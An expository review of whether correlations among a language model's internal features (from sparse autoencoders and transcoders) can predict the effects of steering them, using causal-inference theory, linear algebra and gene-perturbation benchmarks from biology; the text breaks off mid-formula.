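# Predicting the Effects of Steering a Language Model from Correlations Among Its Internal Features

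## The question and the background it needs

Steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it turns a prompt into an answer, without changing its weights or the prompt. Researchers steer models to make them refuse more readily, to correct a bias, or to test whether some internal component contributes to a behaviour. They often steer with *features*, which are directions in the activations that tend to be active on a recognisable kind of input, such as mentions of a particular bridge or code with a security hole. The effect of steering a given feature is hard to predict.

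Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give a small example of this in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*. They asked a model for the colour of grass, in one word, and looked at two features that were active on the prompt. Both features are in the middle layers, fire on the word "green", are most active in code that deals with the colour green, and raise the model's score for green-related words. Despite these similarities, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged.

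Could anyone have predicted that difference from data gathered without intervening? It is easy to record which features are active together, and how strongly, while a model processes ordinary text. This produces a very large table of correlations covering every feature. It is still unclear whether such a table helps predict what happens when someone forces a feature up or down. Cell biologists have been asking the same question about genes, with far larger experiments, and their results with elaborate predictors have often been discouraging.

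### Features and how to push on them

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the *residual stream*, for each token position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back, so later layers work on the sum of what earlier layers have added. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the stream as a shared channel with readers and writers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into *logits*, one score for each possible next token.

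The individual numbers in the stream rarely mean much on their own. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, work from the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in this space, and fit in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. If so, steering along one direction also pushes slightly along others, because the directions are not exactly perpendicular.

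A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train to recover such directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant offset, and d₁ is the *decoder direction* of feature 1, the vector that the feature contributes per unit of activity. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so few features are active at once. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that the features did not capture.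 *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs with between about 16,000 and a million features for Google's open Gemma 3 models.

The two "green" features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate the computation of the model's feed-forward sublayers, whereas an SAE only reconstructs a vector. Each transcoder feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the stream at that layer and all later ones. Both tools supply directions with rough labels, which can be used in the same way to steer the model.

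The plainest way to push is to add a multiple of the direction to the stream:

h′ = h + αd

In this formula, h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, d is the decoder direction, and α is the coefficient that sets the steering strength. The model then computes its remaining layers from h′ as usual. Another method is to scale a feature by multiplying its existing activation. For *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration in 2024, Anthropic increased the activation of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude's replies began to centre on the bridge. One can also remove a feature by setting its activation to zero.

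Scaling and removal are special cases of the additive formula. If a feature has activation a in some context, multiplying it by m changes the stream by (m − 1)a times d. Removal therefore means α = −a. Ameisen and colleagues often set features to the opposite of their original value, which means α = −2a. Scaling and removal do nothing in a context where the feature is inactive, whereas addition changes the stream in every context. Clamping holds the feature at a fixed value. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, avoided it because a clamp lowers the feature where it is naturally strong and raises it where it is weak, so the same intervention has opposite signs in different contexts. When two steering experiments seem to disagree, the first thing to check is whether they used the same kind of intervention.

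### Where a prediction can come from

A prediction of what steering will do can use observed statistics, the model's weights and derivatives, or records of earlier interventions. These kinds of evidence are easy to confuse, and it is important to distinguish them.

Observed statistics come from running the model on text and recording its activations without changing them. They include how often and how strongly a feature is active, which other features are active on the same tokens (*co-activation*), and how the strengths correlate. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on these statistics. The method records activations over a set of texts and fits a regression that predicts later features from earlier ones, with a penalty that drives weak links to zero. Its stated aim is to find which components influence which,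 not to measure the size of each causal effect.

Weights require no text at all. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measure how crowded a feature's surroundings are by averaging the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the 50 nearest others, all of which they can compute from the SAE's weight matrix alone. Derivatives do require a context, since they depend on the state of the stream. Duan writes the effect of a small push on a later feature j as

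Δuⱼ ≈ α ∇φⱼ(h) · d

where φⱼ(h) is the activation of feature j as a function of the stream and ∇φⱼ(h) is its gradient, the list of its sensitivities to each number in h. Stacking the gradients of all later features gives a *Jacobian*, a matrix which, multiplied by αd, yields a forecast for all of them together. Nobody has to intervene to compute it, but it is a different kind of evidence from a correlation. A derivative comes out of the mechanism itself and gives the exact effect of a vanishingly small push. What it leaves open is whether the approximation survives a push of useful size, or a change of context.

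Records of earlier interventions are the measured results of steering other features or perturbing other genes. Such records have helped predict the effects of perturbations in cells. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) reports that the only approach that consistently outperformed the others was a linear model already trained on a separate dataset of perturbations.

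Published methods often combine weights with co-activation. Goel and colleagues characterised the "green" features by using target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) to rank the later features each one connects to. Ameisen and colleagues define TWERA as the product of two factors. The first is the connection in the weights between an earlier feature i and a later feature j, which is the inner product of what i adds to the stream with what j responds to. The second is E[aᵢaⱼ]/E[aⱼ], an average of i's activation in which each token counts in proportion to j's activation. Because only the second factor measures co-activation, if TWERA forecasts steering well, its success cannot be credited to correlation alone.

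Duan's forecasts also depend on steering results, though less obviously. Every statistic they use is available before anyone steers the feature in question, but the regression that combines the statistics gets its coefficients from the measured results of steering other features. This design is sensible, but it supports the claim that a few hundred interventions plus statistics that take little compute can forecast the next intervention. That claim is weaker than the claim that the statistics suffice alone.

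### What there is to predict

Researchers also differ in what they try to predict. Khan and colleagues ask whether a feature steers the model at all, and how strongly it must be applied. They measure this by the smallest coefficient in a fixed grid that raises a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points over 100 prompts. The "green" case is a yes-or-no version of the same question.

A feature that steers the output may do so inconsistently. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) separately examines how similar a feature's effects are across contexts, and cites earlier findings that steering sometimes worked against the intended direction. Duan calls this similarity *stability* and computes it as the mean cosine between the change in the logits in each context and the average of those changes. A value of 1 means that steering changes the logits in the same direction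 in every context, while a value near 0 means that the changes have almost no direction in common.

*Collateral spread* measures how much else changes when a feature is steered. Duan counts how many features in a fixed panel from a later layer change by more than 0.05, then divides the count by the size of the effect on the logits. The division keeps a feature from seeming to have few side effects just because steering it has little effect overall.

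The most demanding target is the full vector of downstream changes, which specifies which later features rise or fall in a given context, and by how much. Anyone who had this vector for the logits and all later features in every context could calculate stability and collateral spread from it. They could not calculate the vector from those two measures, because two features could each disturb forty others and have the same collateral count without disturbing any of the same features.

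This is the only target that matches what biologists try to predict. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues score a predictor by the distance between the predicted and observed activity of 1,000 genes after a perturbation that was not in its training data. Goel, Khan and Duan and their colleagues all forecast much less, typically a rank or a single number for each feature. A rank correlation of 0.5 on collateral spread may be useful to someone choosing features, but it is not comparable to a benchmark result on gene expression because the two measure different skills.

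### Perturb-seq, the biologists' version of steering

A cell copies its active genes into RNA, and the amounts of RNA from all its genes make up its *transcriptome*, which gives a fair picture of what the cell is doing. *Perturb-seq* is an experiment that changes the activity of many genes, generally one or two per cell, and then measures each cell's transcriptome separately. It makes these changes with CRISPR, in which a short guide RNA leads a protein to a chosen gene. In a variant called CRISPR interference, the protein turns the gene down without cutting the DNA. This reduction is called a knockdown. All the cells grow together in one pool, so the experimenter has to find out afterwards which cell received which guide. Ordinary single-cell sequencing does not capture guide RNAs, because they lack the tail it uses to capture other RNA. According to the review *High‐Content CRISPR Screening*,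 the first Perturb-seq experiments, published in 2016, solved this by pairing each guide with a barcode sequence that can be read along with the cell's other RNA.

*Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* (Replogle, Saunders and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to the scale of the genome, targeting all 9,866 genes expressed in a line of human leukaemia cells. That screen and two smaller ones yielded more than 2.5 million good-quality cells. In the leukaemia cells, the median target gene lost 85.5% of its activity, but only 2,987 of the 9,608 perturbations tested for an overall shift (about 31%) detectably changed the transcriptome, compared with 1.9% of controls whose guides targeted nothing. A forecast of "no change" is therefore close to right for most genes, and any more sophisticated forecast has to be compared with that baseline. According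 to *PerturbPlan*, researchers now use data of this kind to train and test models that predict the effects of perturbations nobody has yet performed.

The parallel with steering runs as follows.

| In a cell | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Gene | Feature |
| Cell, of some type and in some state | Context: a token position in some text |
| Knockdown or activation of a gene | Steering a feature down or up |
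| Transcriptome after the perturbation | Later features' activations, and the logits, after steering |
| Correlation of genes across unperturbed cells | Co-activation of features across ordinary text |
| Perturbing two genes in one cell | Steering two features in one run |

The analogy is inexact in places. For instance, a researcher can run a language model on the same context with and without steering, but sequencing destroys the cell, so biologists must compare different groups of cells.

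### Why predict what one could simply try

Biologists want predictions because they can't test every combination of genes. *Scalable in vivo cardiac functional genomics with compressed AAV-Perturb-seq* describes large-scale Perturb-seq as still "prohibitively expensive", and the 9,866 genes in the leukaemia screen form about 49 million pairs. The double-perturbation data that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used cover 124 pairs.

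Intervening on a language model takes very little effort by comparison, and a single steered run is enough to measure the change in every later feature. There is therefore no point in predicting the effect of steering just one feature in one context.

Testing steering directly takes a completion for every combination of feature, strength and prompt, so the total grows quickly. Khan and colleagues tried eight nonzero strengths on 100 prompts, or 800 completions per feature, for at most 300 features in any one setting. The same sweep over a whole dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 13 million completions, which a well-funded laboratory could perhaps manage. Testing pairs of features would take far more. The same dictionary contains about 134 million pairs, and trying each on 100 prompts at a single strength would take more than 13 billion completions. A dictionary of a million features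 contains some 500 billion pairs, each of which would need testing on many prompts. Direct testing also can't cover contexts that a steered model will meet only after it goes into use.

A predictor is useful only if it takes less compute than the steering trials it replaces. Decoder geometry takes almost none. Observed statistics need one pass over a body of text, and the stored activations can then be reused for every feature. A derivative needs a backward pass in each context, which takes about as much compute as a steered run. A steered run measures how one feature affects all later ones, while a backward pass estimates, to first order, how all 16,384 directions affect one later feature or logit.

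## What correlations can and cannot say about interventions

A correlation between two features reflects how they vary together under their usual circumstances, but steering raises one feature without those circumstances. Whether the correlation still helps predict the effect of steering depends on what caused the features to correlate. In a linear system, one can work out the answer exactly.

### Seeing and doing

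The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes seeing from doing. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x happened to occur, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone brings x about in every case. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines both using a *structural causal model*, which consists of a set of variables, a function that computes each variable from its direct causes and some background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. Observing means letting all the functions run. Intervening on x means replacing its function with a constant and leaving the others unchanged. Clamping a feature is an intervention of this kind. Additive steering is milder, since it keeps the feature's function and adds a constant to the result.

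Their running example is an invented drug that kills the three-quarters of patients who have no natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients always survive if they take it. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, which in this population only resistant patients have. The records therefore make the drug look effective, since 74% of treated patients survive and only 32% of untreated patients do. But if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would.

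Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any structural causal model, there is another that produces exactly the same observational data but gives a different effect for some intervention. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* also covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. They show that observation, intervention and counterfactuals remain distinct in almost every model, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero.

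One of their constructions is relevant to steering. It uses two fair coins to determine whether a patient gets a treatment and whether the patient recovers. In the first model, one coin determines treatment, the other determines recovery, and the treatment does nothing. In the second, a patient gets the treatment when the coins match and recovers when the first coin is heads. The treatment would also cure patients whose first coin is tails and second is heads, but they never get it without an intervention because their coins don't match. Both models produce the same data, with each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery occurring a quarter of the time. If everyone gets the treatment, however, half recover in the first model and three-quarters in the second.

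Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it is sometimes possible to infer the effect of an intervention from observational data. Partial knowledge of the mechanism, such as which variables can influence which, is often enough to do so. Anyone who has the functions themselves can compute the effect.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Pearl's distinctions to language models. The activations at some layer may accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request, but changing them might not change the refusal rate, because something else encoded in an earlier layer may affect both the activations and the refusals. In a familiar example from the paper, a linear probe (a classifier trained on the activations) detects a concept with high accuracy, but steering along the probe's direction doesn't reliably change behaviour.

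*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) points out an exception. Observing a variable and setting it give the same probabilities in a language model when the only variable conditioned on is the root, which has no causes inside the model. The prompt is a root variable, but a feature in a middle layer isn't, since anything computed before it could be a common cause of the feature and the output.

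### Two features and a misleading slope

Take two features, A and B, at the same layer and token position. Each has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A later feature U depends only on B:

U = 2B

Steering A up by one unit does not change U, because B stays where it was. Someone who has records of A and U, but not of B, might regress U on A and get a slope of Cov(U, A)/Var(A) = 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If they took this slope as the effect of steering, they would wrongly predict that U rises by 1.6.

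The slope correctly describes the records. In contexts where A is one unit higher, B is on average 0.8 higher, and U rises with B. But the slope can have the wrong sign as a forecast of steering, as with the drug. If U = 2B − A, the slope on A is 0.6, but steering A up by one unit lowers U by 1.

Regressing U on both features recovers the true mechanism. The coefficients a and b must reproduce the two observed covariances, so a + 0.8b = 1.6 and 0.8a + b = 2. The only solution is a = 0 and b = 2.

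The correlation between A and B can't come from either one influencing the other, because both are parts of a single vector that earlier layers have already produced. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, identify the preceding text as the common cause. In their toy example, the verb "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. One direction encodes which verb is coming and another encodes its number, but the verb determines the number. This dependence comes from the language the model saw, and setting the number direction to a new value would leave the verb direction unchanged.

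A correlation between two genes may partly reflect a direct influence, because the product of one gene can switch on another within the same cell. Two features at the same layer and position, however, can influence each other only through the text the model goes on to generate. When one feature is steered, an SAE applied to the resulting vector may still show a change in the other, because their directions overlap. This overlap is geometric and does not depend on how often the features occur together.

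Some evidence suggests that off-target effects don't simply follow correlations in the data. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) steered one concept at a time in the small model Pythia-70M and used probes to measure the effect on the others. With every SAE tested, steering moved the intended concept but also significantly moved unrelated ones. Raising the correlation between concepts in the training data, even to 0.9, left the pattern of interference qualitatively similar. A probe can respond to overlapping directions, so this is weaker evidence about the model's behaviour than about its representations.

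### The general linear case

The same reasoning works with any number of features. Let h be the upstream state, and suppose that the downstream features u are

u = Jh + ε

where J is a matrix of effects and ε is noise independent of h. Let S be the covariance matrix of h. Steering by one unit along a direction d replaces h with h + d, so it changes u by

Jd

An observer who only has records might instead project h onto d, which gives the single number dᵀh, and regress u on it. The covariance of u with this number is JSd, and the number's variance is dᵀSd, so the slope is

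JSd / (dᵀSd)

J multiplies d in the expression for steering and Sd/(dᵀSd) in the expression for the slope. The second vector is the average change in the whole upstream state that accompanies a one-unit rise in the projection. So the slope accurately predicts the effect of a different intervention, one that moves the feature together with the features that usually vary with it. In the example, the second vector is (1, 0.8), and J(1, 0.8) = 1.6.

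If d has length 1 and is an eigenvector of S, then Sd = λd for some number λ, which cancels and leaves Jd. The slope then equals the steering effect whatever J is. Eigenvectors of S are its principal components, whose scores are uncorrelated with one another in the data. For other directions the two can agree by luck, as they do for B:

| Direction steered | Slope from records | Effect of steering |
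|---|---|---|
| A alone, (1, 0) | 1.6 | 0 |
| B alone, (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Both up, (1, 1)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| A up and B down, (1, −1)/√2 | −1.41 | −1.41 |

The last two rows are eigenvectors. Unfortunately there is no reason for the decoder direction of an interpretable feature to be one.

It helps to rewrite the slope for SAE features, whose activations need not be projections onto their decoder directions. If the SAE's reconstruction error is unrelated to its features, the slope of u on the activation of feature i is

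Jdᵢ + (the sum over other features j of bⱼᵢ Jdⱼ)

where bⱼᵢ is the average rise in feature j when feature i rises by one unit. The first term is the steering effect. The rest is the effects of the features that tend to be active alongside it. A table of co-activations contains the numbers bⱼᵢ but not the effects Jdⱼ, so by itself it can't show how much of an observed slope to subtract.

Neuroscientists faced a closely related problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish *filters* from *patterns*. A filter is a set of weights for extracting a signal from the measurements. A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. In their simplest example, channel 1 records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat,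 and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), because subtracting channel 2 removes the interference. Someone who read those weights as a map of the brain signal would wrongly conclude that it is equally strong in both channels. In another example, the best classifier gives a channel with no information about the task twice the weight of the channel that has some.

They prove that any linear filter has exactly one matching pattern. For a single filter w it is the data covariance times the filter, divided by the variance of the extracted signal:

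a = Sw / (wᵀSw)

This is the same vector as in the slope formula, with w in place of d. If someone measures a concept with w and then steers by adding the pattern a, the effect is Ja, which equals the slope of u on the measured signal. So in a linear system, observational regression correctly predicts the effect of steering along the pattern. But the pattern also includes features correlated with the measured one. For the filter (1, 0), which measures A, the pattern is (1, 0.8), so steering along it moves B as well.

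A steering vector made from a probe's weights is a filter. A common alternative, contrastive activation addition, uses the difference between the average activations on examples with and without some behaviour, which is a pattern in the classification setting of Haufe and colleagues. Filters and patterns are proportional when the measured channels are uncorrelated. Haufe and colleagues say this is hardly ever true of brain recordings, and we shouldn't expect it to be true of a residual stream either.

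### Recovering the effects by regression, and what goes wrong

Regressing u on the whole upstream state at once removes the influence of companions. Because the noise is independent of h, Cov(u, h) = JS, and if S is invertible

J = Cov(u, h) S⁻¹

We can then calculate the effect of steering in any direction, including ones nobody has tried, from records alone. This doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem, because the derivation also relies on assumptions about the mechanism. It assumes that h influences u and not the reverse, that the influence is linear, and that nothing outside h affects both. A transformer's architecture guarantees the first assumption, but the other two are less certain.

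Consider something left out. If the true relation is u = Jh + Kr + ε, and the regression omits r, it returns

J + K Cov(r, h) S⁻¹

so the effects of r leak into the coefficients to the extent that h predicts r. In a transformer, r includes the residual stream at other token positions, since attention carries information from earlier positions into later layers, and neighbouring positions share a context. If the regression uses SAE features in place of the full vector, r also includes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. This would matter less if the error were unrelated to the features. But Duan cites work by Engels and colleagues in which substantial parts of SAE error were predictable from the original activation.

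Features that nearly duplicate each other make coefficients hard to estimate, even when no relevant feature is missing from the records. If A and B had a correlation of 1, the coefficients (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0) would all fit the records equally well, and only steering could distinguish them. If the correlation is below 1, the best-fitting coefficients are unique, but estimating them precisely takes more data. With two features of correlation ρ, the standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as large as it would be for uncorrelated features, which is 1.7 times at 0.8 and 7.1 times at 0.99. A penalty that pushes weak links to zero, like the one Yin and colleagues use, makes the result simpler, but it may keep whichever near-duplicate happens to fit slightly better.

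Correlations also help measure how far a steering step goes outside the data. The length of a step d in standard deviations, allowing for correlations, is √(dᵀS⁻¹d), where S is the features' covariance matrix. The step (1, 0), which raises feature A by one standard deviation and leaves feature B unchanged, has a length of 1.7 if the correlation between A and B is 0.8, and 7.1 if it is 0.99. If B rose by its usual amount too, the length would be exactly 1 in both cases. Steering only one of two closely linked features therefore produces a state that ordinary text almost never produces. Guerner and colleagues say explicitly that their method varies a concept independently of everything else in the vector, and so gives weight to combinations that have zero probability under the model.

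A straight line fitted to ordinary data may not hold in such states. It can fail badly, as in the coin example, where the entire effect occurs in a combination that never appears in the data. It can also fail when a later layer partly cancels a push to an earlier feature. If the cancellation is proportional to the change in the feature and also happens in ordinary contexts, the regression coefficient already includes it. If it happens only when the feature is unusually high, or when the feature is absent but its companions are present, the data won't show it and the forecast will be too large.

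### Computing the derivative instead

None of this would matter much if we could look up J, and in a language model we nearly can. Bareinboim and colleagues treat full knowledge of the mechanism as out of reach in most practical settings, but the functions inside a network are stored on disk. Biologists have no such record for a cell, so they have to estimate its responses from data.

For a network the relation between h and u is curved, so J depends on where one stands. Expanding u around the current state gives

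u(h + αd) = u(h) + αJ(h)d + (terms in α² and higher)

where J(h) is the Jacobian in that context. Dropping the higher terms leaves the first-order approximation, αJ(h)d. Standard software computes the derivatives from the weights. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) does this, with a variant it calls the detached Jacobian, for open models including Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. It also uses the matrix to steer. The matrix computed once for the phrase "The Golden Gate" could push the continuation of "Here is a painting of the" towards the bridge.

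In the A and B example, differentiation gives (0, 2) even if the correlation is 0.99 or 1, because it doesn't use the correlation. Other token positions and the SAE's error don't bias it either, since the calculation runs through the actual network with its full state. Errors can still come from the size of the step and the change of context.

The approximation drops terms that grow with the square of the step, so doubling α doubles the predicted effect but roughly quadruples the error. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes this growth and advises small interventions, while *First-Order Steering* (2026) uses Taylor's theorem to bound the dropped terms. But useful interventions are often not small. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards honesty at layer 19, with strength measured relative to the median length of the residual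 vector at that layer. The model frequently produced incoherent text above a strength of 1.0, and the researchers settled on 1.0, which made the added vector about as long as the activation it was added to.

Normalization and feature thresholds make large steps behave differently from small ones. Transformers rescale the residual vector before each sublayer, so adding a long vector shrinks everything else in proportion. SAE features also have thresholds. An inactive feature has a derivative of zero, so the first-order approximation predicts no change in it, even if a slightly larger push would activate it. This could be a serious omission when counting disturbed features, as Duan does. One could instead approximate the change in the feature's input before the threshold and then apply the threshold. Duan uses the first-order formula only to motivate the choice of certain statistics, and the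 forecasts don't compute these gradients.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured curvature directly. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they took the loss on a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as the first word of a refusal, and estimated its second derivatives with respect to the steering vector. The largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest, depending on the model, task and layer, and only 1–5% of a typical steering vector's squared length lay along the sharpest directions. Their formula splits the curvature into two parts. The first comes from converting logits into a loss and would be there even if the logits responded linearly to steering. The second comes from nonlinearity in the network itself, and only this part is error in αJd. They report that the first part typically dominates. They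 attribute steering that works on some inputs and backfires on others to changes in J from input to input, which is a problem of context more than of step size.

One response is to average the Jacobian across contexts. As *How to train your model organism* describes it, the *Jacobian lens* of Gurnee and colleagues approximates the expected Jacobian from a given layer to the final one. By Stein's lemma, if h is Gaussian, the coefficients from regressing u on h, Cov(u, h) S⁻¹, equal the average Jacobian, even when u is a nonlinear function of h. Activations aren't Gaussian, and sparse features are very far from it, so the two will differ in practice. Still, the lemma suggests that a good regression could at best estimate the average effect of a small push. That average can be close to zero for a feature with large effects of opposite sign in different contexts.

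### A covariance that picks out separate concepts

Covariance can also help to choose a steering direction. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) ask when a vector changes one concept without changing others. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary freely without changing the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable.

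Park and colleagues study the model's last step. The model turns a context into a vector λ and has a vector γ for each word, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λᵀγ). Stretching or shearing all the word vectors, with a compensating change to the context vectors, leaves every probability the same. Training therefore doesn't determine the ordinary angle between two concept directions, and a cosine similarity of zero has no guaranteed meaning. They instead look for an inner product (a rule for measuring angles) that makes separable concepts perpendicular.

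To find one, they assume that if someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is independent of its value on any separable concept. Learning that a random word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leads to a family of inner products, from which they choose the simplest:

⟨γ₁, γ₂⟩ = γ₁ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ₂

The paper acknowledges that it has no principle for preferring this member of the family. With this choice, the vector added to the context to change concept W is Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, where γ_W is the average difference between word pairs such as "king" and "queen".

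The covariance here is computed from the model's weights, with every word in the vocabulary weighted equally, so it doesn't measure how often features activate together on text. Park and colleagues note that separable concepts may well be correlated in natural text for non-causal reasons. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe trained on text could learn that association, but their direction would not include it. The method works because they chose a population of words in which they had reason to expect separable concepts to be independent, and there is no such guarantee for feature correlations computed from ordinary text.

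They tested it on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. Most pairs of concept vectors were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, except within clusters of related concepts such as verb forms. For the prompt "Long live the", adding increasing multiples of the male-to-female vector eventually made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. In contexts like this one, the vector raised the score of "queen" relative to "king" without affecting capitalisation, measured by the score of "King" relative to "king".

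The perpendicularity is weaker evidence than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that it appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 28 pairs of languages in three newer models. They accept that rescaling by a covariance in a high-dimensional space can produce near-perpendicular vectors by itself, and rely instead on the exceptions, which matched known similarities between languages.

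The steering result is better evidence, but it comes from after the last layer, where prediction is easiest. There, logits are a linear function of λ, so J is constant and the first-order approximation is exact at any step size. Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers, where most feature steering takes place, to future work. Even at the output, changing the odds between chosen words is a modest result. When Marinov and colleagues added language vectors, the log-odds shifted systematically, but the vectors gave only limited control over the text the models then wrote.

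## Benchmarks of models that predict unseen gene perturbations

A cell has no weights to differentiate, so biologists have often used deep networks to predict what a knockdown would do. The most ambitious of these are *foundation models*, large networks that researchers train on data from millions of single cells and then adapt to particular tasks. Researchers usually train them by hiding the activity of some of a cell's genes, often 10–30%, and having the network reconstruct the hidden values from the rest (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*).

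A network can do this only by learning how genes vary together. The best-known foundation models learned it from unperturbed cells, so they are in effect elaborate summaries of the statistical dependencies observed among genes. Their developers expected this knowledge to carry over to interventions.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested that expectation in a 2025 benchmark that compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple baselines. Two were scGPT and scFoundation, foundation models whose developers had presented them as able to predict the effects of perturbations. The team adapted three other foundation models (Geneformer, scBERT and UCE) to the task by adding a linear readout. The remaining two were deep networks of other kinds. GEARS extrapolates from one gene to another using the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes do, and CPA predicts combinations of perturbations.

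### Two genes at once

The data on pairs came from an experiment by Norman and colleagues, who used a form of CRISPR that increases gene expression in K562, the leukaemia cell line from the genome-scale screen. They perturbed 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the networks on all 100 single perturbations and a random half of the pairs, then had them predict the effects of perturbing the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits. They measured error as the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the predicted and observed log expression of the 1,000 most active genes.

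The no-change baseline predicts that the cells will look like unperturbed controls. The additive baseline predicts

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

where y_A and y_B are the average expression profiles after perturbing gene A and gene B separately, and y₀ is the profile of the controls. Since the scale is logarithmic, adding effects means multiplying fold changes. If A alone doubles the activity of some gene and B alone triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold rise. Neither baseline uses any data on pairs.

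All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. They also did worse on other selections of genes and on Pearson delta, the correlation between the predicted and observed changes from control. Pearson delta ignores whether the predicted changes are too large or too small overall, so the networks did not do worse only because they got the scale wrong. The networks were trained on the same 100 single perturbations that the baseline used, plus 62 pairs.

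An additive forecast for a pair of genes requires measuring the effect of perturbing each gene separately, but 100 such measurements are enough to forecast all 4,950 pairs.

Deep networks might improve on the additive baseline by predicting *interactions*, which the baseline can't do. An interaction occurs when the combined effect of two perturbations differs from the sum of their separate effects. To find the real interactions, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues subtracted the additive expectation from the observed value for each of the 1,000 genes under each of the 124 pairs. Most of the differences were close to zero. At a false discovery rate of 5%, they counted 5,035 of the 124,000 as interactions. They then scored each model on whether its predictions departed from additivity for the same genes and pairs. A departure counted as a predicted interaction if it exceeded a threshold, which they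 varied over all possible values.

None of the networks predicted interactions better than the no-change baseline. This baseline predicts an interaction wherever the separate effects of two perturbations add up to a large change. For example, if each perturbation raises a gene's expression by one unit, the additive expectation is a rise of two, the baseline predicts zero, and the difference of two counts as a predicted interaction. The predicted interaction is always buffering, in which the combined effect falls short of the sum. Buffering was the most common kind of interaction in the data, accounting for 2.3% of all values, compared with 0.6% for synergy, in which the combined effect exceeds the sum. The networks also mostly predicted buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and when they did they were usually wrong.

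Some of the models made predictions close to those of the no-change baseline. Two haemoglobin genes, *HBG2* and *HBZ*, repeatedly appeared among the top predicted interactions, across different models and different pairs. Most of the models predicted almost no change in these genes, even though the individual perturbations affected them strongly. More generally, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT for most genes did not vary from one perturbation to another, and those of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the real responses.

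### A gene that nobody has perturbed

The additive baseline cannot predict the effects of perturbing a single gene that has no measurements of its own. A model must instead relate that gene to genes that have been perturbed. GEARS does this through shared Gene Ontology annotations, and the foundation models are supposed to do it through relationships they learned in pretraining. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested this on three knockdown datasets, scoring predictions for between 24 and 210 unseen perturbations in each. One dataset came from an experiment by Adamson and colleagues in K562 cells. The other two came from screens by Replogle and colleagues of genes that cells need to grow, one in K562 and one in RPE1, a line of retinal cells.

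The simplest baseline here is the mean baseline, which predicts that the new knockdown will produce the average profile of the knockdowns in the training data. The other is a linear model that starts from this average and corrects it:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

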